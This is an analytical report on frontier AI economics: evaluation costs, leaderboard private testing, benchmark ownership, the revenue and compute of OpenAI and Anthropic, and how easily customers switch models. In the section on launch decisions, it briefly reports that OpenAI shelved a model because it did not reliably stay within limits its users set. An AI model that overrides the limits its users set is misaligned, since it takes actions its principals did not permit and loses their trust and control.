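| Agent sweep, once | $40,000 | 0.0008% | 0.02% | 0.03% |
| Agent sweep, eight times | $320,000 | 0.0064% | 0.15% | 0.23% |
| 150 versions, eight times each | $9.2 million | 0.18% | 4.2% | 6.5% |

The invented programme is deliberately wasteful. A real developer would run short tests on most versions and pay its own computing cost, which is lower than the list price. Repeated testing can still be expensive for a small developer. Hugging Face cites a finding that testing every saved version of EleutherAI's small Pythia models might cost more than pre-training them. But a company that can pay to train a frontier model could also pay any plausible testing bill.

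Academic groups and journalists can struggle to pay for evaluations, since a single run of one agent benchmark can cost $2,829. A research group might publish a study of six models on PaperBench with three runs each, which would cost about $171,000. Kapoor and colleagues' project has paused evaluations of new models while it works on reliability. Specialist organisations have more money, but not much by frontier standards. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a $600,000 grant for computing in July 2026, enough for about 30 runs of its Erdős benchmark.

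The cost of evaluation is a much bigger barrier to the people who would check a developer's claims than to the developer's rivals. One cheap remedy is to stop paying for the same test repeatedly. The EvalEval Coalition maintains a shared format for publishing complete results, and estimates that having each expensive run serve two groups instead of one would save more than all the methods of shortening tests.

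### Private tests on a public leaderboard

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, avoids much of the cost by relying on volunteers' votes. Developers can also enter unreleased models under false names and see their scores in private. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million of these votes and found that a few large companies used this private testing heavily. Meta tested 27 private variants before it released Llama 4.

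Testing many variants and publishing only the best inflates the score even if the variants are identical. If 27 copies of one model each collect 1,000 votes against equally strong opponents, each rating has a standard error of about 11 points by the usual Elo formula. The highest of the 27 ratings is on average about two standard errors too high, so the developer gains about 22 points by luck. With 3,000 votes per copy, the gain falls to about 13 points.

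Arena replied that the bias was around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that it disappears as new votes arrive. It also objected to a simulation in the study that showed gains of over 100 points, because Singh and colleagues had chosen the spread of the scores. The arithmetic above supports Arena on the size of the effect for identical models. But 11 points could still be worth about six places, since only 39 points separated the leader from the model in 22nd place in late November 2026.

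Real variants differ from each other, so selecting among them also gives the developer the variant that Arena's voters like best. Arena regards this as a benefit of the service. It is one if voters want what paying customers want, but a company that buys a model to review contracts can't assume that they do.

Private testing also gives developers data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together got 29.7%. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9% on a test drawn from Arena's prompts. Arena replied that the test uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so it cannot show how the model would do with human voters. That is a fair objection, but a model that learns what Arena users tend to ask would probably do better with them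 too.

Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Several of the study's researchers worked at Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard, and Arena says it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025, more than for xAI or OpenAI. One of their disagreements is mostly about definitions. Arena put the share of open models at 40.9% and objected that the study reported 8.8%. The 8.8% covers only fully open-source models, and the study's total rises to 38.6% when open-weight models are included.

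Arena has since changed some of its rules. By September 2025, LMArena stated that every provider may test several variants, and it marked scores as preliminary until enough new votes arrived after release. Arena's April 2026 policy also requires developers to keep a listed model available for at least 30 days. It gives most public models a roughly equal chance of appearing, whereas the earlier rule favoured high scorers. Arena also publishes a list of retired models, as the study recommended.

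Two of the study's main recommendations have not been adopted. Developers can still withdraw a private variant without publishing its score, and the policy refers to the system's capacity instead of setting a fixed number of variants. Arena also still shares conversations from private tests with the companies that enter them. These rules formally apply to all developers alike but favour those with many variants to enter.

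Arena now sells to the companies it ranks. It launched a paid evaluation service in September 2025, and its annualized revenue reached $100 million by June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar* (2026). LMArena named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the laboratories it works with in January. There is no evidence that customers get better rankings, but buyers who doubt the rankings have few alternatives, since the only other startup that ranked models by public vote closed in March.

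### Who owns the questions

Private questions keep models from seeing the answers in advance, but somebody has to pay experts to write them. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. The funding became public only after OpenAI announced its o3 model and advertised a score of 25.2% on the benchmark, against 2.0% for the best earlier model. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* relays a claim that the more than 60 mathematicians who helped write the problems had not known about the funding.

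According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems, and can see all the questions and solutions except the solutions to a holdout set of 50. Epoch AI may test any company's model on the problems but needs OpenAI's written permission to share them. Epoch AI's staff also described a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the material, and there is no evidence that OpenAI broke it. But even without training on the problems, a developer that can read them has an advantage over its competitors because it knows what kind of mathematics the benchmark covers.

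Mistakes can also go unnoticed in private tests. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 135 of FrontierMath's 350 problems and removed 12 more, 42% of the original set in total, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Outside mathematicians might have found the errors sooner if they had been able to read the problems, but publishing them would have ruined the test. OpenAI paid for the audit and still has exclusive access to part of the benchmark.

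Epoch AI has arranged its later projects differently. It alone owns *Open Problems*, a collection of unsolved research questions with programs that check proposed answers, and sells access to those programs to anybody. OpenAI was the only buyer when the collection launched in July 2026, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*. Epoch AI has published both the problems and the code for the Erdős benchmark, so any developer can use it. But the benchmark will not last long as a test of new discovery, because mathematicians and AI models had together solved 17 of the 68 problems by late October, by Epoch AI's count, and future models may learn those solutions in training.

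Epoch AI depends on the industry less than these episodes suggest. Most of its money comes from grants, including $22.7 million from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving in October 2026, and its clients include Google DeepMind and xAI as well as OpenAI. A developer can also commission a private test for far less than it costs to train a model, but a company without a large customer base first has to find out what the test should include.

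### When a test result can stop a launch

In 2026, safety test results began to determine who could use a new model. Anthropic's verification programme for Claude Mythos 5.2 is one example. In September, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity on its own risk scale. It restricted the model's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers, Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). A shortage of compute can also lead a developer to limit a launch.

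OpenAI went further with the next version. It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October, because the model did not reliably stay within the limits its users set, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra was on the Intelligence Index by mid-November, so the decision seems to have delayed OpenAI by only weeks.

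In these cases the developer ran the test and judged the result. Outsiders have begun to get a larger role. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting independent evaluators, and OpenAI promised to match this. Later in September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord that includes an external auditor. An evaluator inside the company could see model versions that are never released to the public and that outsiders cannot buy access to. The developer still decides how much the evaluator sees, unless a law requires otherwise.

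The laws differ in whom they cover. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Its heavier duties, such as disclosing how much outside evaluators were involved, apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and its developer must test it for serious dangers. Under the middle assumptions for Chinese training runs, a run of that size costs about $22 million, less than Z.ai spent on final training runs in one year. The European threshold therefore covers models well below the frontier, while California's heavier duties fall on companies that can easily afford them.

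For a small developer, tests cost little next to training, though specialists in biology or cybersecurity may cost more, and no public figures show how much. Developers of open-weight models face a harder problem because once anyone can download a model, they cannot restrict it to verified customers or withdraw it if a danger appears later. If an open model came close to the abilities that led OpenAI to restrict Astra, its publisher would have to either release the weights to everyone or withhold them, and withholding them would leave companies that build on free base models without their next starting point.

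## What does a large customer base give back to model development?

Customers can contribute to later models in up to three ways. Their payments buy compute, their requests show the developer what to train for, and serving many customers may make each answer cheaper to produce. The evidence is good for payments, thin for requests and weakest for cheaper answers. A developer that withholds a model gives up what customers would have paid for it.

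### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

AI companies usually quote a run rate, which is the revenue of a short period extended over a year. The period can be a quarter, a month or one day, according to Forlini's *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (2026), and OpenAI declined to explain how it calculates its own run rate. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, a reprint from The Wall Street Journal, describes the method as adding revenue from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent usage. Different sources vouch for the figures below.

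| Figure | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, run rate at the end of September 2026 | close to $50 billion | its chief financial officer, in an interview |
| OpenAI, run rate at the end of November | about $50 billion | unnamed sources |
| OpenAI, annual recurring revenue in late September | nearly $70 billion | unnamed sources |
| OpenAI, third-quarter revenue | $10 billion | one unnamed source |
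| Anthropic, third-quarter revenue | $16.96 billion | its prospectus, unaudited |
| Anthropic, third-quarter revenue times four | $67.8 billion | calculated from the prospectus |

Anthropic's row shows a quarterly figure because the prospectus it filed on 2 November left the October run rate blank (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

The $70 billion figure for OpenAI that Mills (2026) reported for Axios in *Scoop* doesn't fit the other numbers. It would mean $5.8 billion of revenue in September alone. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* implies about $6.7 billion for the whole second quarter. July and August together would then have brought in $4.2 billion, less than two average months of the previous quarter, when sales were supposedly surging. The sources may have counted signed contracts that had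 not yet produced revenue.

The lower figure is better supported. If OpenAI's revenue grew steadily to 50% above the previous quarter's, the company took in about $3.8 billion in September, an annual rate of $45 billion, which is close to the chief financial officer's figure. The same calculation for Anthropic, whose revenue grew 47%, gives about $77 billion. The Straits Times warns that the two companies have calculated revenue differently in the past, so the ratio between them is rough, but Anthropic was clearly ahead.

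### How sales turned into chips

Anthropic's customers began paying for its research only recently. Tom's Hardware calculated the figures below from the prospectus, and the third row converts the percentages into dollars.

| Anthropic | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion |
| Cost of serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
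| Left after serving costs, partner fees and marketing | $0.02 billion | $10.8 billion |
| Compute for training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |

In the first half of 2025, the money left over would have covered about 2% of the research compute, and investors paid for the rest. In the first half of 2026, it would have covered the research compute 1.8 times. Anthropic still made an operating loss of $693 million in those six months because it had other costs, including salaries and share-based pay.

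Anthropic's revenue grew faster than its compute costs because it had ordered most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. In the second quarter of 2026, revenue was nearly 15 times what it had been a year earlier, while compute costs were four times as high, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Each dollar spent on compute brought in $2.08 of revenue, up from $0.40 at the start of 2025.

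Anthropic's compute bill then rose from $5.6 billion in the second quarter to nearly $10 billion in the third, while revenue rose by $5.4 billion. Roughly 80 cents of every additional dollar of sales went on compute, and revenue per dollar of compute fell back to about $1.70. About half of the bill, $5 billion, was for short-term capacity, which Anthropic says costs significantly more than capacity under its multi-year contracts. This short-term spending and a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations turned an operating profit of $974 million into a loss of $567 million.

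Anthropic has also committed future revenue. Its minimum purchase commitments rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion in mid-2026. By 10 November its commitments and leases together came to $900.9 billion, with $70.7 billion due by September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). The amount due by September 2027 is slightly more than a year of revenue at the third quarter's rate. If necessary, Anthropic could cover it with its cash, short-term investments and available credit, which totaled $146.6 billion in September, before the share sale raised another $81 billion, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Later payments will be harder to cover. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* estimates that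 annual revenue has to reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup the spending.

OpenAI's customer base helps it obtain compute mostly by attracting investment, since its revenue does not cover its costs. In 2025 it reportedly had $13.07 billion of revenue against $34 billion of costs, and close to half of those costs went to Microsoft, its largest compute supplier, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. In the third quarter of 2026 it lost $10.9 billion from operations on revenue of $10 billion, according to an investor presentation described in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). OpenAI plans to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, more than the $40 billion of revenue it would make in a year at that quarter's rate.

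Sales still matter to OpenAI because they persuade investors to cover the difference between its revenue and its spending. When growth stalled in the autumn, OpenAI cut the size of its funding round and its target valuation, and Forlini reports that it was struggling to raise even the smaller sum. It has more than $130 billion on its balance sheet, enough to last nearly three years without new funding at the $45 billion it reportedly expects to burn in 2026. But it has also committed to around $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade.

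By comparison, Anthropic has used little of its investors' money. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports that it has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion on hand.

### Fourfold growth in a threefold world

If revenue and funding let the two companies expand faster than everyone else, their share of the world's compute has to rise. In the illustration by Epoch AI that starts the two at 20%, the yearly gain of a third comes from quadrupling their computing power while the world total triples. After t years their share is:

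share = 20% × (4/3)ᵗ

That gives 27% after one year, 36% after two, 47% after three, 63% after four and 84% after five. The doubling time is ln 2 ÷ ln(4/3), or 2.4 years, which Epoch AI rounds to 2.5.

The starting point is about right. OpenAI and Anthropic together had an estimated 2.9 million H100e in December 2025, about 18% of the 16 million in operation. The growth rates are much less certain. They match what happened in 2025, but Epoch AI says this is too little evidence for a stable trend. Small changes in these rates matter a lot. If the two companies' compute grew 3.5-fold instead of fourfold, doubling their share would take 4.5 years.

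To quadruple its compute in a year, a developer has to spend about three times as much, because chips become only around 30% more cost-effective annually. Revenue would have to grow by about a third every quarter to keep up. Anthropic's was still growing fast enough in the third quarter, at 47%. OpenAI's grew by nearly 50%, but its run rate was then flat for two months. Unless that changes, OpenAI can keep quadrupling its compute every year only with investors' money, and investors have become more cautious.

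OpenAI and Anthropic also need other companies to give up chips. Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI compute and use much of it to choose advertisements and videos, a profitable business they have no reason to cut back. For OpenAI and Anthropic to reach 84%, those uses and every other AI company would have to fit into the remaining 16%.

Once the two companies held most of the stock of compute, sustaining fourfold growth would require the whole industry to more than double its capital spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. Otherwise the two companies' expansion would slow, though chips would keep improving and a fixed amount of compute can still train new models. OpenAI's plans already point to a slowdown. It forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, and if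 that means 12, its power capacity will grow about 2.5-fold a year, down from threefold.

### Selling answers or doing research

A chip serving customers can't run experiments at the same time. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and inference in 2025, after giving research the larger share in 2024. The amount of compute for research still grew, because half of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 was more than twice its entire fleet a year earlier.

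Anthropic spends a much smaller share of its compute on customers. In the first half of 2026, paying customers accounted for at most 27% of its compute bill, and free users for at most another 7%. Much of the difference comes from Anthropic selling mainly to businesses. More than 11,900 of its customers had each brought in $100,000 or more over the previous 12 months. ChatGPT has about 100 million paying customers, who make up 8.5% of its weekly users, so OpenAI serves nearly 1.1 billion people a week who pay nothing. OpenAI says ChatGPT's advertising revenue recently reached $3 billion a year, which is less than $3 per free user.

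What does research lose when chips go to customers? Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, works with a formula in which the pace of research depends on the square root of the compute it gets:

pace ∝ (research share × total compute)^½

Halving the research share cuts the pace to 1/√2, or 71%, of what it was. An 18-month research programme would finish 7.5 months late if the fleet stayed the same size, but only 4.1 months late if the fleet doubled every six months, because the slower programme would reach its later stages when more chips were available.

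The square root is an assumption, and the paper's actual subject is whether customers or capability research should give up compute for safety work. A regulator decides the split and the developer has no aims of its own, so the model can't show how OpenAI or Anthropic weighs the two uses. It also takes the fleet's size as given, which leaves out the main commercial reason to sell inference, to buy more chips with the proceeds.

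Adding that reason changes the result a great deal. Only the product of research share and fleet size matters in the formula, so a developer that halves its research share loses nothing if the extra sales make its fleet twice as large as it would otherwise be. Anthropic's accounts suggest this can work. In the first half of 2026, it had about $4.50 left, after all serving, partner and marketing costs, for every dollar it spent on serving customers. But that is an average, and the next customer is normally worth less (Gan assumes half as much). The money also buys research compute only after a delay, or at the higher price of short-term capacity.

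Too little research eventually hurts sales as well. OpenAI's revenue jumped after it launched GPT-6 in September 2026 and stopped growing after the lukewarm reception of GPT-6.2. The Journal's unnamed sources largely blame GPT-6.2 for the stall, although Google had released a popular model in late November and Anthropic had cut its prices.

A developer can avoid part of the choice by letting a cloud company serve its model on the cloud company's chips in return for a share of the revenue. Microsoft does this with OpenAI's models. Epoch AI estimates that counting those chips would add around 25% to OpenAI's total compute. OpenAI earns less per sale this way and doesn't control the chips.

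### The memo and the Mythos launch

In April 2026 OpenAI told investors in a memo that it had added compute earlier and more consistently than Anthropic, giving it a critical advantage in meeting demand. The Decoder's *OpenAI tells investors its infrastructure gives it an edge over Anthropic*, which relays a Bloomberg report, describes the memo as probably a reply to Anthropic's announcement of Mythos, a more powerful model than its earlier ones. OpenAI had an obvious interest in making this argument, because critics had called its building programme too expensive and the investors reading the memo would have to pay for it.

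Anthropic had offered Mythos only to selected partners, through Project Glasswing, and gave safety as the reason. Some observers wondered whether the company simply lacked the chips to serve so large a model to everyone. They had heard that Mythos might have 10 trillion parameters, nearly ten times as many as Kimi K2.5, but this was speculation based partly on Elon Musk's remarks about one of his own models.

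Both explanations could be true. Anthropic was short of compute, and it rented Colossus 1 only in May, after the announcement. The case for safety is stronger for Mythos 5.2, because a shortage of chips can't explain why Anthropic restricted it in November while selling the same underlying model to anyone as Fable 5.2.

The memo's prediction has held up poorly so far. Anthropic ended 2025 with about a third less compute than OpenAI but earned about 70% more in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI's extra compute did not bring it the customers, though it was right that a shortage hurts a company that is selling well, since Anthropic had to buy expensive capacity at short notice to earn that much.

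### What users teach a model

A developer can learn from customers' requests which tasks to prepare training environments for. Whole sessions are more useful because they record where the model went wrong and how the user corrected it. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish measurements of how much requests or sessions improve their models, so the evidence has to come from other sources.

The nearest thing to a controlled experiment comes from Singh and colleagues, who found that training on Arena conversations roughly doubled a model's win rate on Arena-style prompts. Composer 2 likewise gained most on the test drawn from Cursor's own product, but Cursor changed the training method, the tasks and the amount of compute along with the data, so nobody can tell how much the data contributed. In both cases the models improved on requests like the ones in their training data, which is the improvement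 a company needs if it wants to please the customers it already has.

The benefit to model development grows more slowly than the customer base. Suppose one request in 10,000 involves a particular kind of failure. A developer with a million requests sees it about 100 times, enough to measure its frequency to within about 10%. A developer with 100 million requests sees it 10,000 times and can measure it to within about 1%, but the first estimate was already good enough to decide whether to fix the problem. Beyond a modest size, more users mostly reveal rarer failures. Those can be important, for example in medicine, but a small developer in a narrow field may see more of that field's failures than the developer of a general chatbot.

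The number of users alone doesn't determine which company has the best model. ChatGPT reaches more than a billion people a week, but Anthropic's best model is ahead of OpenAI's on the Intelligence Index. SpaceXAI had Cursor's data, but its Grok 4.7 still trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in programming. Anthropic also has a widely used programming tool, though, so this comparison doesn't show what a company without product data would miss.

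Contracts keep much of the most valuable data out of training. OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard business terms have excluded customers' content from training unless the customer agrees, and companies that give a model their source code or legal files are the least likely to agree. Consumers have weaker protection. ChatGPT users have to opt out if they don't want OpenAI to train on their conversations, and in 2025 Anthropic began asking users of its personal plans whether it could train on their chats and coding sessions.

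Anthropic therefore gets the most revenue from the customers whose content it can learn least from. It can still count how often a tool fails or which features these customers use, as far as their contracts allow. Like Cursor, which studied its own staff for its benchmark, it can also study its employees, who use Claude for the same kinds of work. Studying staff needs no customer's permission, and a small company can do it at little cost if its employees are experts in the field it serves.

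### Whether serving more people costs less

In theory, a service is cheaper to run per answer when it is busy. A chip can process many people's requests in one batch, and it costs about the same to rent whether the batch is full or nearly empty. Suppose a server rents for $100 an hour and can produce 50 million tokens in that time. Its tokens cost $2 per million at full load and $8 per million at a quarter of full load.

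Large services can also run closer to full load, because random peaks and dips in demand partly cancel out. If requests arrive independently and an average of 100 are in progress at any moment, that number typically varies by about 10 (the square root of 100). Leaving room for three times that variation requires 30% spare capacity. With an average of 10,000 requests, the variation is about 100, so the provider needs only 3%. Growing from 100 to 10,000 requests therefore cuts the cost per request by about a fifth. Another hundredfold increase would save less than 3%.

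Most of the saving comes early, at a size many companies can reach. Real customers' demand also isn't independent, because office workers in one region all start in the morning. A developer with customers in several time zones has a steadier load, and one that also does research can run experiments on chips that would otherwise be idle at night. Anthropic treats its compute as "a single, fungible pool", according to the prospectus quoted by Gan.

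In Anthropic's accounts, serving costs fell from 88 cents per dollar of revenue in the first half of 2025 to 15 cents a year later, while revenue grew 14-fold. Scale could explain the drop, but the ratio would also fall if Anthropic charged more per answer, used better chips or ran its models more efficiently. Separating these causes would require the number of tokens served or some other measure of volume. Tom's Hardware suspects that a capacity shortage also held serving costs down, since Anthropic couldn't spend money on chips it didn't have.

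The one clear effect of rapid growth on costs was to raise them. In the third quarter Anthropic had to rent short-term capacity at a premium to meet additional demand, and Nolan reports that its adjusted operating margin, which leaves out share-based pay and the donation charge, fell from 19% to 15%. Customers also got some of the benefit of cheaper serving through lower prices on new models and contractual discounts, which reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million compared with the quarter before.

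Anthropic says that Opus 5.5 costs about 40% less per task to use than Opus 5, through a lower price and improved efficiency, and that its margins did not fall. Such efficiency gains come from research on the model and the software that runs it, which a company with few customers can also do.

A small developer can get the savings from a steady load without a large customer base. Companies such as Fireworks AI, which supplied the inference for training Composer 2, run models for many clients on shared chips. The developer pays the provider's margin but doesn't have to keep its own chips busy.

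## How easily can customers change supplier?

Customers' payments can fund a developer's next model only if the customers stay. Businesses mostly use AI models through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send a request and get an answer. Switching to another developer's model can be as simple as changing one line of code. If nothing else discouraged switching, no developer could charge much more than its closest rivals, however many chips it had.

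### Two sellers of the same thing

In *Up the Stack* (July 2026), Narayanan and Kapur argue that frontier developers' models are largely alike, that customers can switch supplier cheaply, and that sellers can change prices whenever they want. Under these conditions, they expect competition to push the price of inference towards the cost of producing it, leaving little lasting profit for a company that only sells access to a model.

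The reasoning goes back to a nineteenth-century model of competition by the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand. Suppose two developers have each spent $1 billion on equally good models that last a year, and each pays $1 to serve a unit of a million tokens. Customers want a billion units a year, whatever the price. If both developers charge $4, each sells 500 million units and has $0.5 billion left after paying for its model. But if one cuts its price to $3.90, it gets every customer and has $1.9 billion left. The other responds with $3.80, and each has a reason to keep undercutting until the price reaches $1, where both lose the whole $1 billion they spent on their models. Economists call this the Bertrand paradox, because two sellers are enough to eliminate the profit.

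Switching costs soften this result, but they have to be large for developers to cover their costs. Suppose a customer uses 100,000 units a year and would spend $50,000 of staff time on switching. A rival that charges $0.50 less per unit would save it just enough in the first year to cover that expense, so its current supplier can charge $1.50 when the rival charges $1. But each developer needs to charge $2 above cost on its 500 million units to recover the $1 billion. Switching would then have to cost this customer $200,000, twice what it costs to serve it for a year. The switching cost would have to be even higher for a customer that expects to stay with the new supplier for several years.

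Sellers in Bertrand's model also have unlimited capacity, but AI developers in 2026 do not. If each developer had chips for at most 600 million units and one sold at cost, the other would still have at least 400 million units of demand to itself and could charge those customers far more than $1. A chip shortage therefore keeps prices up even if no customer is loyal. Narayanan and Kapur acknowledge the recent scarcity but regard it as a phase of a young industry. Nobody can predict with confidence when chip supply will catch up with demand.

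### Six earlier building booms

To support the theory, Narayanan and Kapur look at six industries that needed enormous investment: railways, electricity, telecommunications, commercial aviation, cloud computing and chip manufacturing. In the first four, most of the value went to the businesses that used the infrastructure. American railways brought direct and indirect returns estimated at 15% a year up to 1860, while demand exceeded capacity. Capacity then caught up and many of the companies went bankrupt. In the fibre-optic boom of the late 1990s, telecom capacity grew 186,000-fold in seven years, prices crashed, and about $2 trillion of stock-market value disappeared. Airlines typically keep 2–4% of their revenue as profit, often too little to cover their cost of capital.

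Cloud computing has become more like software, which makes it harder for customers to change supplier. Cloud companies sell managed services that a customer's own programs come to depend on, charge for moving data out, and sign customers up to spend a minimum amount. Customers who need the most advanced chips have few alternatives because the Taiwanese company TSMC has a near-monopoly on manufacturing them.

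No developer of frontier models has a monopoly, and three of them are closely matched. Business software has kept gross margins of 75% or more for decades, partly because an extra copy of a program costs nothing and a program can earn money for many years. By contrast, every answer from a model uses computing power, and a model is out of date within months. Narayanan and Kapur conclude that developers will follow the cloud companies and move "up the stack" into finished products that are hard to leave.

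Six cases are a small sample, and the two exceptions are the industries closest to AI. The history is better evidence that infrastructure builders often lose money than that AI developers will do the same.

### The investors' reply

Morningstar's *Moats and Monetization in AI*, a November 2026 research report for investors, takes the same worries seriously but reaches a more optimistic conclusion. Its analysts think the leading developers are building durable advantages that are not yet fully formed. They expect profits to rise as more computing power goes to serving customers, because serving a frontier model has a gross margin of around 80%. They also argue that usage improves the models and tools, which attracts more usage. In their view, the leaders will also have lower costs because of training know-how, bulk discounts on compute, concentrated talent and custom chips.

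The margin is plausible. Anthropic's serving costs were 15 cents per dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026, far from the Bertrand outcome, in which competition pushes prices down to marginal cost. This doesn't settle the argument, because a chip shortage would also produce high margins. Morningstar counts both of Anthropic's first two quarters of 2026 as profitable, but the prospectus shows a combined operating loss of $693 million, so the analysts are probably leaving out share-based pay or other costs. Bulk discounts exist, but Anthropic still paid a premium for short-term capacity in the third quarter. The published evidence on the feedback loop between usage and quality mostly concerns the kinds of requests the developer already receives.

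Morningstar also argues that customers won't turn to free Chinese models. It says these models rely on distilling American ones, so they can follow the frontier but not pass it, and it doubts that American companies will run large workloads on them, given the national security risks. UA.News' *Coding platform Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models*, which relays a CNBC story, gives reason to question the second claim. Two House of Representatives committees spent several months investigating how American technology companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting Chinese models. They attributed the spread to low cost, easy customisation and near-frontier performance, and found no American open model that matched the price and performance buyers wanted. Cursor, whose Composer 2 started from Kimi, told the committees it would explore phasing such models out. American companies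 are evidently willing to use Chinese models, but political pressure may stop them.

### What buyers have done so far

The best evidence on switching comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers can use hundreds of models through one connection and switch between them easily. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) combines OpenRouter's public records with company-level data from Microsoft's Azure cloud.

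On OpenRouter, the top model usually kept its place for only a few months. The ten most-used models in December 2025 together had 20% of the market four months earlier, and none had existed ten months earlier. Anthropic, Google and xAI each led at some point during the year.

Individual companies look much more settled. In any month, more than half used a single model. The share using several rose from about 25% to 50% between mid-2023 and mid-2025, but most of these still put over 90% of their usage through one model. Demirer and colleagues interpret this as experimentation. A company can use one model at a time and still replace it often, so the two findings are compatible.

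Customers can replace a model without changing supplier. A new model in Anthropic's Sonnet series took customers mainly from older Sonnets and hardly affected other developers' models. The successful releases of Gemini Flash 2.0 and Grok Code Fast 1 did not immediately take usage from other models. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025), an earlier study of OpenRouter, also found that releases differ in this way, and that adoption of a new model settles within weeks. Much of the turnover on the leaderboard could therefore come from upgrades and new usage, and fewer customers may be changing supplier than the rankings suggest.

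These patterns also suggest that models are not interchangeable. Programmers choose models close to the frontier, while people who want translation or role-play use much less capable ones. Even among models with similar benchmark scores, customers pick different ones for different jobs.

Both datasets have big gaps. OpenRouter handles just under 1% of the inference market, according to *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025). Its users have chosen a service built to make switching easy, so they are probably among the least loyal customers. The Azure data may instead overstate loyalty. At the time Azure sold OpenAI's models but not Anthropic's, so a company that stuck to one model there may have had fewer alternatives. Neither dataset covers ChatGPT subscribers, people who use AI inside office software, or what companies buy directly from developers.

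Surveys of business spending reach more companies but give less detail. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta (2026) found that firms spent $1,358 per employee on AI in 2025 and expected to spend $2,068 in 2026. Multiplying the 2026 figure by the number of private-sector employees outside farming gives about $280 billion, excluding government and household spending. The survey figures don't show which suppliers get the money. Anthropic and OpenAI together were earning about $108 billion a year at their third-quarter rates. Even if all of that came from American firms, more than 60% of the $280 billion would go elsewhere. Because firms expect their AI budgets to grow by about half in a year, a developer can gain a lot of business without taking customers from a rival, so switching may matter more once growth slows.

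### Cheaper intelligence, steady bills

Researchers agree that AI has become much cheaper, but their figures differ because they measure different things. The last column converts each price drop into a halving time.

| Source | What got cheaper | Fall | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | A fixed level of performance, April 2023 to March 2025 | more than 10-fold | under 7 months |
| Morningstar | A fixed level of intelligence | more than 90% in under two years | about 7 months or less |
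| Demirer and colleagues | Performance that was the best available in 2023 | about 1,000-fold by late 2025 | under 4 months |
| Du | Mid-tier models | not stated | 1.55 years |
| Du | Economy models | not stated | 1.10 years |

The last two rows come from *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026), a single-author preprint that also reports that token prices have fallen about 600-fold since 2020. Prices within each tier probably fall more slowly because the models keep improving. An economy model from 2026 can do far more than one from 2023, and buyers pay for part of that improvement.

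Demirer and colleagues found that the average price paid per token stayed roughly constant, because customers moved to better models as the old ones became cheap. The journal version, *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, confirms the thousandfold fall. According to an extract in the German-language newsletter post *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, the median intelligence score of the models in use, weighted by tokens, rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025.

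Falling prices alone can't prove the commodity argument, since better chips and software also make answers cheaper to produce. Open-weight models are a better test because anyone may host them. By late 2025 more than 20 companies were serving some of the same models, which made the market very close to the one Bertrand described. Some of these hosts discounted heavily or even gave access away. Prices for closed models, which only their developers control, were higher and more stable.

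Open models cost about 90% less than closed models with the same benchmark scores, yet they never had more than 30% of OpenRouter's tokens. At 30% of the tokens and a tenth of the price, they would receive about 4% of the spending. Customers were evidently paying for something that benchmarks don't measure, perhaps reliability, trust or better performance on their own tasks. This is the best evidence against treating frontier models as a commodity.

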